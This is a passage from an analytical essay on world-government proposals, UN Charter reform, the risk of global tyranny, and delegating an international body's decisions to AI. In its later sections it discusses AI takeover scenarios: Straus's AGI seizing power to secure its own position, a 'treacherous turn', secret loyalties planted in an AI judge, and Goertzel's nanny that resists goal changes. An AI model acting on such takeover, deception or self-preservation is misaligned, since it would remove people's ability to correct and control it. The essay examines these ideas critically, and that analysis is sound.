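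American, Chinese and Indian delegates would together hold about 21 percent of the seats in the second chamber. If they all opposed the limit on a dangerous technology, it would pass under a three-quarters threshold but fail under a four-fifths threshold. If the limit had economic significance, Bummel would also require the agreement of governments that pay two-thirds of the budget. It would then fail, because the other governments pay only 57 percent. The three national parliaments could not block the limit afterwards, since that would take a quarter of the UN's members, or 49.

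A Joint Security Committee would replace the Security Council. Governments would elect twenty of its thirty members from the Assembly, and the parliament would elect the other ten from its own members. The committee could order sanctions or force by a two-thirds vote, with no vetoes, and a simple majority of either chamber could cancel the order.

The European Parliament is the best precedent for a world parliament. It began in 1952 as an assembly of national legislators with little power, held its first direct elections in 1979, and now shares in making most EU law. Supporters of a world parliament want to start the same way. The General Assembly can create an advisory parliamentary assembly as a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the Charter, and no permanent member can veto it. Bummel expects the assembly's members to then press for real powers.

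The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that international organisations could ever be democratic. He argued that citizens already find it hard to control foreign policy at home and have even less influence over international bodies. An Indian delegate in Bummel's parliament would represent about 19 million people, while each of Tuvalu's two delegates would represent about 5,000. Turnout in European Parliament elections fell from 62 percent in 1979 to 43 percent in 2014, then rose to 51 percent in 2024.

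Countries without free elections are a harder problem. The Communist Party would choose China's delegates, who would presumably vote together, while India's would divide between rival parties, so China would have more influence than India despite having fewer seats. Bummel suggests that secret votes might protect delegates from pressure by their governments. But secrecy would also prevent voters from knowing how their delegates had voted, which would remove much of the point of electing them.

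An advisory assembly could usefully question officials and expose waste, and there would be little risk if it failed. The objections to a parliament that makes binding law are much stronger, and creating one would require changing the Charter.

### How to change the Charter

Chapter XVIII of the UN Charter contains two procedures for amendment. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members (129 of 193) must adopt an amendment. The same number of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional processes.

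Article 109 allows a General Conference of all members to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, so no permanent member can veto the decision. Each state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds vote. The changes take effect only when 129 members ratify them, including all five permanent members.

A permanent member can block an amendment simply by not ratifying it, whereas abstaining in the Council does not block a resolution. Domestic politics can also prevent ratification. The United States normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of its 100 senators can stop an amendment that every government supports.

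The smaller states accepted the veto in 1945 partly because they expected to review it. Haner calls this the "San Francisco promise" and describes a commitment to hold a conference within ten years. But Article 109(3) of the UN Charter only required that the proposal for a conference go on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth annual session if nobody had called one by then. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then approve the proposal.

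In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed, although the Soviet Union voted against it. Ryan (2026) explains in *Reviewing the UN Charter* that no government has managed to fix a date since. Bummel treats the lower threshold for calling a conference as still available, but Article 109(3) refers to "that session", which supports Ryan's view that the threshold applied only in 1955.

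Permanent members have sometimes changed their minds about amendments. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. Ryan thinks the large number of newly independent states changed the permanent members' calculations. But the amendment only added elected seats, and no amendment has weakened the veto.

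Later attempts to enlarge the Council have failed. In 1997 Razali Ismail of Malaysia, who chaired the Assembly's working group, proposed five new permanent members without vetoes and four more elected members, according to the Stimson Center's *Revising the United Nations Charter*. Secretary-General Kofi Annan offered two other models in 2005, and negotiations since 2009 have produced no agreed plan. The permanent members are part of the difficulty, but other states also disagree with one another. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats, while regional rivals such as Pakistan and Italy oppose creating any new ones.

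### The campaign for a review conference

In September 2025 campaigners launched a coalition called Article 109 to press for a conference, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025). The foundation supports the coalition, and Democracy Without Borders reported that the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest had announced a $1 million grant.

Several governments have spoken in favour of reviewing the Charter. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a conference in November 2024. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in September 2025, and Romania did so in the General Assembly in mid-2026, according to Haner. Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to start considering amendments. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. She also wanted more permanent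 and elected seats on the Council, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese PM Takaichi voices support for ICC, rule of law*.

These governments are far short of 129, and they do not all want the same thing. Haner notes that 148 countries called for UN reform in September 2025, but a government can support reform without wanting to reopen the Charter. Mint's *World leaders almost all agree on one thing* reported in September 2026 that the permanent members showed no interest in giving up power.

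Ryan accepts that an amendment is unlikely but still argues for a conference. A conference would give a voice to the more than 140 members that did not help found the UN, and put public pressure on the permanent five. Governments could also agree on how to apply the existing text. For example, they could insist that parties to a dispute abstain when the Charter requires it, a rule the Council has seldom applied.

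The UN has changed before without amending its Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which some early commentators took to mean that an abstention would defeat a resolution. Council members came to read it as allowing abstentions, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted their reading. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this "nonamendment reform" and argues that it has transformed the UN over time. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of any veto.

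Other governments are trying to get permanent members to limit their use of the veto. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members not use it in cases of mass atrocity. Britain joined in September 2026, bringing the number of supporting states to 128, one short of two-thirds, according to Gulf News' *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes*. The pledge is not binding, and it requires little of France and Britain, which last cast vetoes in 1989. The United States, Russia and China, which still use their vetoes, have not joined.

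These examples only partly support Ryan's case, because governments made all the changes without a review conference. A conference might produce more changes at once, but it might also take years and end in an argument that leaves the UN weaker.

Some governments fear that a conference would reopen commitments on human rights and gender equality. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, replied in CIVICUS's *GLOBAL GOVERNANCE* (2026) that attempts to weaken such commitments in the General Assembly had failed to win a two-thirds majority. Charter amendments would need the same majority. Ryan points out that this requirement might not prevent a damaging declaration, which needs no ratification, and suggests that states agree on the conference's scope beforehand.

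Small states also have protections to lose, because the Charter gives them an equal vote in the Assembly and prohibits larger states from attacking them. If they demanded an end to the veto, large countries might ask for weighted voting in return. Small states could refuse, because 65 votes would be enough to block a recommendation. But a great power could threaten them one at a time, as the United States did at the International Maritime Organization.

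Failing to reform the UN also has risks. The World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* warns that states will bypass a UN that cannot reform, and cites new proposals such as the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up. The Standard's *Dissolving and reconstituting UN is the only structural alternative* argues that only a new charter could remove the veto, but that the permanent members would probably block that too.

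After a catastrophe, the founders of a new body would not need to follow the UN's amendment rules, just as the UN's founders did not amend the League's Covenant. They would have to decide how hard their charter should be to change. Bummel proposes requiring four-fifths of both chambers to approve amendments, with no vetoes. A lower threshold would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would let a majority give the body powers that its members never agreed to.

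A new charter could also avoid a weakness in the 1945 promise of a conference to review the UN Charter, which left the veto in place if governments failed to agree on holding one. It could make special voting rights expire after twenty years unless two-thirds of the members renewed them. The veto could then lapse the way the UN's expert panel on North Korea did when its mandate was not renewed. Powerful founders would probably resist such a clause, especially if they expected other states to catch up with them.

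## How much power to enforce, and the danger of a world tyranny

A veto weakens an international body, but it also makes the body harder to turn against its members. If the founders gave up their vetoes and created a force that could defeat any state, nobody could stop its commanders if they began to rule badly. This is the tyranny objection to world government. It has four premises:

1. A body that can make every state obey needs inspectors, money and armed force.
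2. A faction, a powerful member state or the body's own officials could take control of these and use them for their own ends.
3. No independent state would remain to resist them.
4. Nobody could escape by moving abroad.

If all four are true, one seizure of power could harm everyone on Earth for a very long time. The objection applies most clearly to a world government with general powers. Whoever captured an agency with a few hundred inspectors and no troops would gain much less.

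### Kant and Rawls on despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a world of separate states, despite the constant risk of war, to one in which a single power had overrun the others. He thought laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

In the same essay, Kant also wrote that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom, accept common laws as individuals do, and form a state of nations that would finally include every people. He settled for a voluntary federation because states did not want anything stronger. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant was worried about a world state that some powers forced on others. If she is right, his objection is much weaker against a federation that peoples choose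 to join.

Following Kant, John Rawls warned in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a world government would end in despotism or civil war. But he also thought that an ideal United Nations could impose sanctions on states that gravely violated human rights, and sometimes intervene by force, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that people in the mid-twentieth century had too little in common to support a world government willingly, so one would need authoritarian methods to hold together.

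However, an empire in constant civil war is not a stable tyranny, and the despotism Kant describes eventually collapses. The collapse could kill as many people as a world war, but the survivors could start again. The risk of a world tyranny is a much stronger objection if that tyranny could last.

### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could become a lasting tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He starts with how the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany was defeated in war, but Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions starved. Their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands. Caplan concludes that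 these regimes softened because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them.

He thinks those leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to overthrow. A world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better-run country to envy and no competitor would overtake it if its economy stagnated.

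Technology could also make succession safer for the rulers. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might keep doubters out of the ruling party, and that longer lives might keep the same leader in power. AI systems that took over policing could make such a regime even harder to remove.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin stresses that people could not escape a world government. People can now "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country, so governments that want to keep workers and investment have a reason to treat people well. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, Somin both favours free migration and opposes a world state because people need somewhere else to go.

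Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20 percent chance of a single world state. Caplan admits the numbers involve guesswork, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower.

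The estimate rests on little historical evidence. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation, because the events were so closely connected. Some regions of a world federation would also be better governed than others, so its officials could still compare them unless a tyrant had first made every region alike.

Caplan's figure of 0.1 percent may be too low for a different reason. He expects any world government to begin democratically, because he doubts that one country could keep a decisive technology to itself long enough to subdue the rest. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a state with a decisive lead in AI could end the present system of independent states. Refusing to build a world government would not prevent a tyranny that arose this way.

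### Bostrom's case that weak governance may be fatal

Nick Bostrom takes the opposite danger more seriously. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he argued that a singleton, whether democratic or dictatorial, could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. He accepted that putting control in one place also concentrates the risk, because a bad singleton would affect all of civilisation.

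*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a stronger reason to take that risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might by default destroy the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but some would, and governments could not watch everyone.

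Bostrom thinks three features of the present world would make such a discovery disastrous. States have limited means of preventing crime, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use the weapon. Effective policing within each country would help with a weapon that individuals can make. The world would need global governance if states had strong reasons to strike first, or if each state gained from an activity that ruined everyone.

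Uneven policing would also be dangerous. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members had a 99.9 percent chance of preventing such an attack from its territory in a given year. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one failed that year would be about 18 percent.

In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for people making forbidden weapons. He does not recommend building this now, and warns that a despot could use it. His argument depends on whether a technology exists that is dangerous enough to require such surveillance, which nobody knows. If one does, the power that could prevent a catastrophe would closely resemble the power people fear in a world tyranny.

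### Tännsjö's route through despotism

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks the danger of a world tyranny is worth accepting. In *Global Democracy* (2008), he argued against Kant and Rawls that a world government is necessary and desirable, because cooperation among sovereign states cannot solve problems such as war and environmental damage.

Critics had objected that no state has ever come into being without violence. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), Tännsjö accepts this and proposes a global despotism followed by democracy. For a 2024 seminar at the University of Oslo, he explained that climate change makes the matter urgent because it comes with a timeline. National democracies could continue under the despot, but their countries would no longer be sovereign.

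The weak point is the promised change to democracy. Some dictatorships have made that change. Taiwan's ruling party, for example, lifted martial law in 1987, after 38 years, and later allowed free elections. But Taiwan depended on the United States for its security, and its leaders could see the advantages of being accepted by other democracies. A global despot would have neither incentive. A constitution could set a date for elections, but a ruler who commanded the only effective army could ignore it.

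Tännsjö's case is therefore strongest if the alternative is extinction. Caplan, too, concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he worries that people will exaggerate dangers to justify a world government, and thinks history supports moderation more than drastic remedies.

### How bad misrule would have to be

An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off between catastrophe and world tyranny. If a catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year without a strong world body, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent.

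The body lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, but it adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance of permanent misrule. With the body in place, the chance of either in a century is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 percent. The reduction in catastrophe risk is four times the added risk of misrule, so the body is worth having unless permanent misrule is more than four times as bad as the catastrophe.

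The table shows how this break-even point changes with the assumptions. In every row, the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the body is 0.5 percent.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe with the body | Yearly chance of permanent misrule | Chance of either in a century | Body is worth having unless misrule is worse by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% | 4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 12% | 13 times |
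| 0.3% | 0.1% | 33% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 39% | No margin: it must be no worse than the catastrophe |

The 0.03 percent in the table is roughly Caplan's 25 percent spread evenly over a thousand years, expressed as a chance per year. The row with a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe describes a body that takes on great powers but prevents little.

These break-even points compare the risks in a single year. If only the first disaster counts, the case for the body weakens over longer periods. With the original figures, the break-even point falls from 4 to about 3.3 over a century and 1.3 over a thousand years, by which time a catastrophe is almost certain without the body but misrule is also likely with it.

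Judging how bad each outcome would be is harder than doing the arithmetic. After a war that killed a billion people, the survivors' descendants might recover within a few generations. Permanent misrule would affect every later generation, so it could easily be more than four times as bad. Most people would probably consider extinction worse than permanent misrule, although Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be even worse. The body is therefore easier to justify as protection against extinction than against disasters that humanity could survive.

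### Limits on the body's power

The simplest proposed safeguard against misrule is a narrow mandate, which leaves a tyrant less power to capture. But a body with a narrow mandate might be unable to act against a danger its founders did not foresee. Mandates can also grow. Caplan expects that a world environmental agency with effective powers would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy.

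Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should decide it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give states the final say on some subjects and a world authority on others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the European Union, national parliaments can object to a proposed law on the grounds that member states should decide the matter. If a third of their votes support the objection, the European Commission must reconsider. This happened in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only the 2012 proposal. Subsidiarity works badly for dangers like those Bostrom describes, where one careless country can cause a disaster.

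A right to leave lets members escape a body that has gone bad, but it also helps states that want to break the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, less than four years before its first nuclear test.

Expiry dates force supporters to justify the body's powers again at regular intervals. But an opponent can end a useful power just by refusing to renew it, as Russia did with the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. A state could also prepare to cheat and wait for the powers to expire.

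Divided forces would make it harder to seize power, because no single commander would control enough troops. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state, which he thinks is inevitable, could leave national armies in place as long as it could command a collective response to threats. But governments that keep their armies can refuse to send them, as they did during the genocide in Rwanda, or use them against one another.

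Limits on a global institution's power to enforce its orders help states resist tyrannical orders, but they also help states resist lawful ones. Suppose these limits cut the yearly chance of misrule from 0.1 to 0.02 percent but raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. They are then worth having only if misrule is more than 2.5 times as bad as the catastrophe.

### When emergency powers shrink

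A body founded after a catastrophe would probably take some of its powers in an emergency. *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, examines what happens to such powers. His cases include the UN Security Council after September 11, 2001, WHO during two epidemics, and the EU during the euro crisis. In some cases the new powers became normal, which he calls a ratchet effect, while in others opponents forced a rollback.

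Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the result depends heavily on whether the organisation or its critics can make the better case about proportionality. A measure is proportionate if it suits the danger, goes no further than necessary and does not do more harm than good.

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised travellers to avoid Toronto and parts of China, whether or not the governments concerned agreed. Many people thought its response had worked, and in 2005 its member states adopted rules that let its director-general declare international emergencies and issue temporary advice. In 2009 WHO declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than expected. Critics attacked it for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret while governments spent heavily on vaccines. WHO later made its procedures more open.

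The Security Council's sanctions against suspected terrorists show how a court can force a rollback. In October 2001 a committee of the Council added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. States then had to freeze his assets. The committee had not given him a hearing or shown him its evidence.

Kadi challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets. A lower EU court ruled against him in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review measures that the Security Council required. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed on September 3, 2008. It held that EU laws must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, though it did not rule on the Council's resolution itself.

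The Court gave the EU three months to correct the fault. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for listing him, considered his reply and kept the freeze. EU judges annulled it again in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that ruling because the authorities had produced no evidence to support their allegations.

By then the Council had changed its procedure. In 2009 it created an independent ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after it listed him.

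The rollback was limited. The Council can still list people, and the ombudsperson does not cover its other sanctions lists. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted within weeks of the September 11 attacks, is also still in force. It requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime and has no expiry date.

Judicial review can weaken sanctions, which would work badly if courts in every country suspended them while examining the evidence. Review also depends on judges whom the international body does not control. Kadi won because the EU had independent courts and the UN Security Council needed European governments to freeze his money. A world government that appointed all the judges and had its own police would not face these obstacles.

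### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted rules for a modern specialised body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They expect this could take decades.

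The draft would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model. Training that uses 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need approval, while smaller projects would be free of oversight. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility open to inspectors.

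An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It would decide by consensus, so neither could outvote the other. The two could amend the agreement for everyone, while other countries in the agreement could suggest changes but not vote on them. A technical body under a director-general would handle monitoring, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

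Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations. They cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers. The research ban is meant to avoid this, but it would require governments to track scientists as well as machines.

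Members could take "Protective Actions" against anyone who seemed to be building superintelligence, even states outside the agreement. These could include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. The attacking state would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The table compares the draft with the limits discussed above.

| Limit | What the draft provides | Remaining danger |
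|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | It covers AI training, chips and related research | The United States and China can widen it by agreement |
| Subsidiarity | Governments police their own companies | Governments gain new powers to watch researchers |
| Courts | The Executive Council settles disputes | The United States and China can each block a finding against themselves |
| Exit | Members can leave on twelve months' notice | They must first give up or disable their large chip clusters, and remain open to attack |
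| Expiry | The director-general's emergency changes lapse after thirty days without Council approval | The agreement has no end date, and either Council member can refuse to lift the restrictions |
| Divided forces | The body has no army, so members act themselves | A member could use the agreement as a pretext for an attack |

The consensus rule also weakens enforcement. The Council must agree before inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own intelligence operation and receive all the technical body's information.

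The draft may also have come too late to work as designed. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI systems could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. This would be more intrusive. Rendall and colleagues think such automation is arguably already in its early stages, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in building AI.

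Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the central chip facilities, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They propose shared control, narrowly defined powers and openness as safeguards. But they think the present course carries far more risk of authoritarian rule, because a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

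That comparison assumes that those people could control a superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to learn how. If they are right, the race is more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship. The best argument for their agreement is then that it might prevent a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, which is also the strongest reason to accept some risk of misrule.

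The United States and China would remain armed rivals under the agreement, so neither could easily use it to rule the other. But together they could use it against all other countries, which would have no vote to stop them.

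## The case for handing an international body's decisions to AI

The draft agreement on superintelligence would let the United States and China each block a finding against itself, because neither would accept the other as its judge. Some people think rivals might both accept an AI system as judge. It could issue findings without a vote, and could in principle treat every country alike. How much people would give up depends on which decisions they hand over to it.

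### Five degrees of delegation

Suppose two countries, A and B, have ended a war and set up an authority to supervise their ceasefire. Each country appoints three of the authority's six officials, and any decision needs four votes. The authority has drones, cameras and microphones along the border. It also holds a deposit of $5 billion from each country, which it can freeze as a penalty. One night a shell kills four people in a village in B, and the evidence points to A's artillery. The table lists five ways to divide the work between the officials and an AI system.

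| Degree | What the AI system does | If the officials split three to three | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Condenses recordings and witness statements into a few pages | There is no finding | Whether A broke the ceasefire, and how to respond |
| Recommendation | Proposes a finding against A | There is no finding | Whether to adopt the proposal, and how to respond |
| Reversible finding | Issues the finding, which officials can overturn within two days | The finding stands | Whether to overturn it, and how to respond |
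| Automatic sanctions | Issues the finding and freezes $2 billion at once | The money stays frozen | The rules beforehand, and whether to release the money afterwards |
| Self-set mandate | Also decides what counts as a violation and what the penalties are | It makes no difference | Only what the system leaves to them, unless they can shut it down |

A deadlock protects A as long as the system only makes recommendations. Once the system issues findings itself, A's three appointees need a fourth vote to overturn a finding. A similar rule applies to the ombudsperson's recommendations on the UN's al-Qaeda list, but that rule helps people who are already under sanctions, while the ceasefire authority would use its rule to blame a country.

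Officials can lose influence before anyone changes the rules. If the summary leaves out a video of B's own troops moving a gun, officials may never learn that the video exists. Tired officials may also approve whatever the system recommends. If that became a habit, the authority would be close to the arrangement in Isaac Asimov's story about Machines that quietly run the world economy.

With automatic sanctions, nobody considers the particular case. Officials might have spared country A because a drunken gunner fired the shell and A had already arrested him. A system that set its own mandate could go much further. If it detected that shelling tends to follow hostile broadcasts, it might start penalising broadcasters, though neither country had agreed to that.

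The international body that monitors nuclear tests stops well short of handing its decisions to AI. Its computers in Vienna turn readings from seismic and other sensors into a first list of events within about two hours, and analysts then correct the list. Under the 1996 treaty banning such tests, governments judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

### Why go beyond recommendations?

Supporters of giving an AI system more authority can appeal to six premises:

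1. Rivals may trust a machine more than they trust each other.
2. A machine can watch more places than human inspectors can.
3. It can respond before a violation leads to a war.
4. Nobody can bribe it.
5. It can hold future governments to the promises of present ones.
6. After a catastrophe, there may be too few trained officials to do the work.

If the premises are true, an AI authority would make punishment more likely for every country that breaks the rules, including those that can currently veto it.

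The premise about trust is partly right. Before signing, A and B could run the system on thousands of past incidents and check that it gives the same answer when they swap the countries' names. No human arbitrator could sit through that many tests. But somebody has to build the system, supply its chips and update it. A's government would fear that someone had deliberately given the system a secret loyalty to B, and good behaviour in tests would not rule that out. Building the system jointly would help, although it would also teach both countries how to deceive it.

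Wider surveillance is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe sent unarmed monitors to Ukraine, who came to rely on drones and cameras as well as patrols. They recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. The fighting went on, because the monitors could report violations but not punish them. Fighters also jammed and shot at the monitors' drones. The mission closed in March 2022 after Russia blocked its renewal.

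That record supports automatic sanctions, but speed makes errors more dangerous. Suppose the sensors on the border between A and B pick up 1,000 blasts a day. Ten are attacks, and the other 990 come from mine clearance, quarrying and accidents. A system that classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly would detect about ten attacks and report about ten more that never happened, so about half of its findings would be wrong. Officials with two days to review the twenty findings could catch many of the mistakes. Automatic sanctions would freeze the money of a country that had done nothing, and it might retaliate with shellfire.

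Governments can also make sanctions automatic without AI. In 2015, Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran and let any participating country restore the UN's earlier sanctions by reporting serious non-compliance. The sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The procedure had prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but Russia and China called its use invalid and refused to recognise them.

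Human institutions are vulnerable to bribery. In 2005 an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that more than 2,200 companies had made illicit payments to Iraq's government under a UN programme that let it sell oil to buy food. The inquiry also concluded that the programme's director had profited corruptly, which he denied. An AI system has no bank account, and no career to protect. But one side in a dispute could bribe the engineers who maintain the system or the witnesses whose statements it reads, or could fake the sound of the other side's guns. Corrupting one widely used system might also achieve more than corrupting one official.

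A's government may sign the ceasefire and then lose power to a party that wants to resume the war, so B has reason to value a promise that A's next government cannot break. Most of that commitment comes from the deposit, which a foreign bank could hold. An AI system adds to the commitment only if later governments cannot switch it off, which also prevents them from correcting a bad rule. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every law expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that some burdens, such as debts from repelling an invader, benefit people not yet born. A lasting ceasefire benefits them too, but they may still need to change its terms.

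A catastrophe can kill the people who would run an institution. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed 102 UN staff, including the head of the peacekeeping mission, and wrecked most government ministries. After a disaster like that, an AI system abroad could take over some of the work. After a nuclear exchange, however, working data centres and power stations might be as scarce as officials. A shortage of officials also justifies using AI only until new ones are trained.

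These premises are a much stronger argument for using AI to collect evidence and recommend findings than for letting it punish anyone. Even if they are true, the system might not pursue the authority's purpose. If it had learned the wrong goal, its speed and incorruptibility would make it harder to stop than a slow, corrupt committee.

### Robot police and an AI nanny

Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) depicts an extreme form of automatic enforcement. Klaatu, a visitor from space, explains that his people and their neighbours have created a race of robots to police the planets and given them irrevocable power to act against aggression. The robots attack any aggressor at once, so the planets no longer need armies. Humans may govern Earth as they like, but if they take their violence into space, the robots will destroy the planet.

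As a thought experiment, the film shows what perfect deterrence would require. The robots' mandate is narrow, but punishment is certain, and no great power can resist it. The film also assumes that everyone agrees on what aggression is and that the robots never mistake an accident for an attack, though its plot casts doubt on this. After soldiers kill Klaatu, Gort begins to retaliate, and a woman stops the robot by repeating three words Klaatu had taught her. Without this override, Gort might have punished the whole planet for what a few frightened soldiers did.

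In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny". It would delay the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding, until people knew how to make it go well. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and would help abolish disease and scarcity.

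Goertzel's nanny would have several built-in restraints. It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and would stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals. It would also avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But the nanny would estimate what people would think, and they would have no vote to correct a wrong estimate. It would rule for at most 200 years, then give control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel offered the idea for discussion, and it addresses the real difficulty of stopping a dangerous race long enough to think. But people would have to solve much of the problem of controlling a superhuman AI before they gained the extra time to study it.

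### A seat at the table, or a government of its own

Soenke Ziesche, a researcher who had worked for the UN, made a milder proposal in *AI & Global Governance* (2019), a blog post for the UN University. He argued that human biases, short-term politics and national interests lead governments to poor long-term policies, and gave their inaction on climate change as an example. He wrote that AI could help with tasks such as disaster preparedness and infrastructure maintenance. He also wanted international institutions to consider whether AI systems with moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, should take part in governing.

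Giving AI a seat as an adviser is different from giving it one as a participant with moral status. An adviser should be impartial between the parties to a dispute, while a participant would speak for its own interests and could not neutrally judge a dispute that affected them. Ziesche compared leaving AI out with the exclusion of human communities, which he thought had eventually brought down the regimes responsible. But he also warned that a system might cooperate until it was strong enough to turn on people, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. He suggested a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify agreements against an AI race.

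In *AI will create a World Government*, the world-federalist writer Ira Straus (2025) expects AI to take power whether or not people offer it. He starts from the failure of a century of campaigns for a world federation, during which people kept inventing new ways to destroy themselves. He predicts that the first artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human mental work, will improve itself so quickly that nobody can match it, and will then set up a world government to secure global stability and its own position.

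Straus thinks a government run by AI could be gentler than one run by people. Modern states keep order mainly by restraining individual offenders, whereas international bodies have to threaten whole countries. An AI that could find the few people making a dangerous weapon might leave everyone else alone. He admits that the same surveillance could support a tyranny worse than any before, and calls relying on AI a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt.

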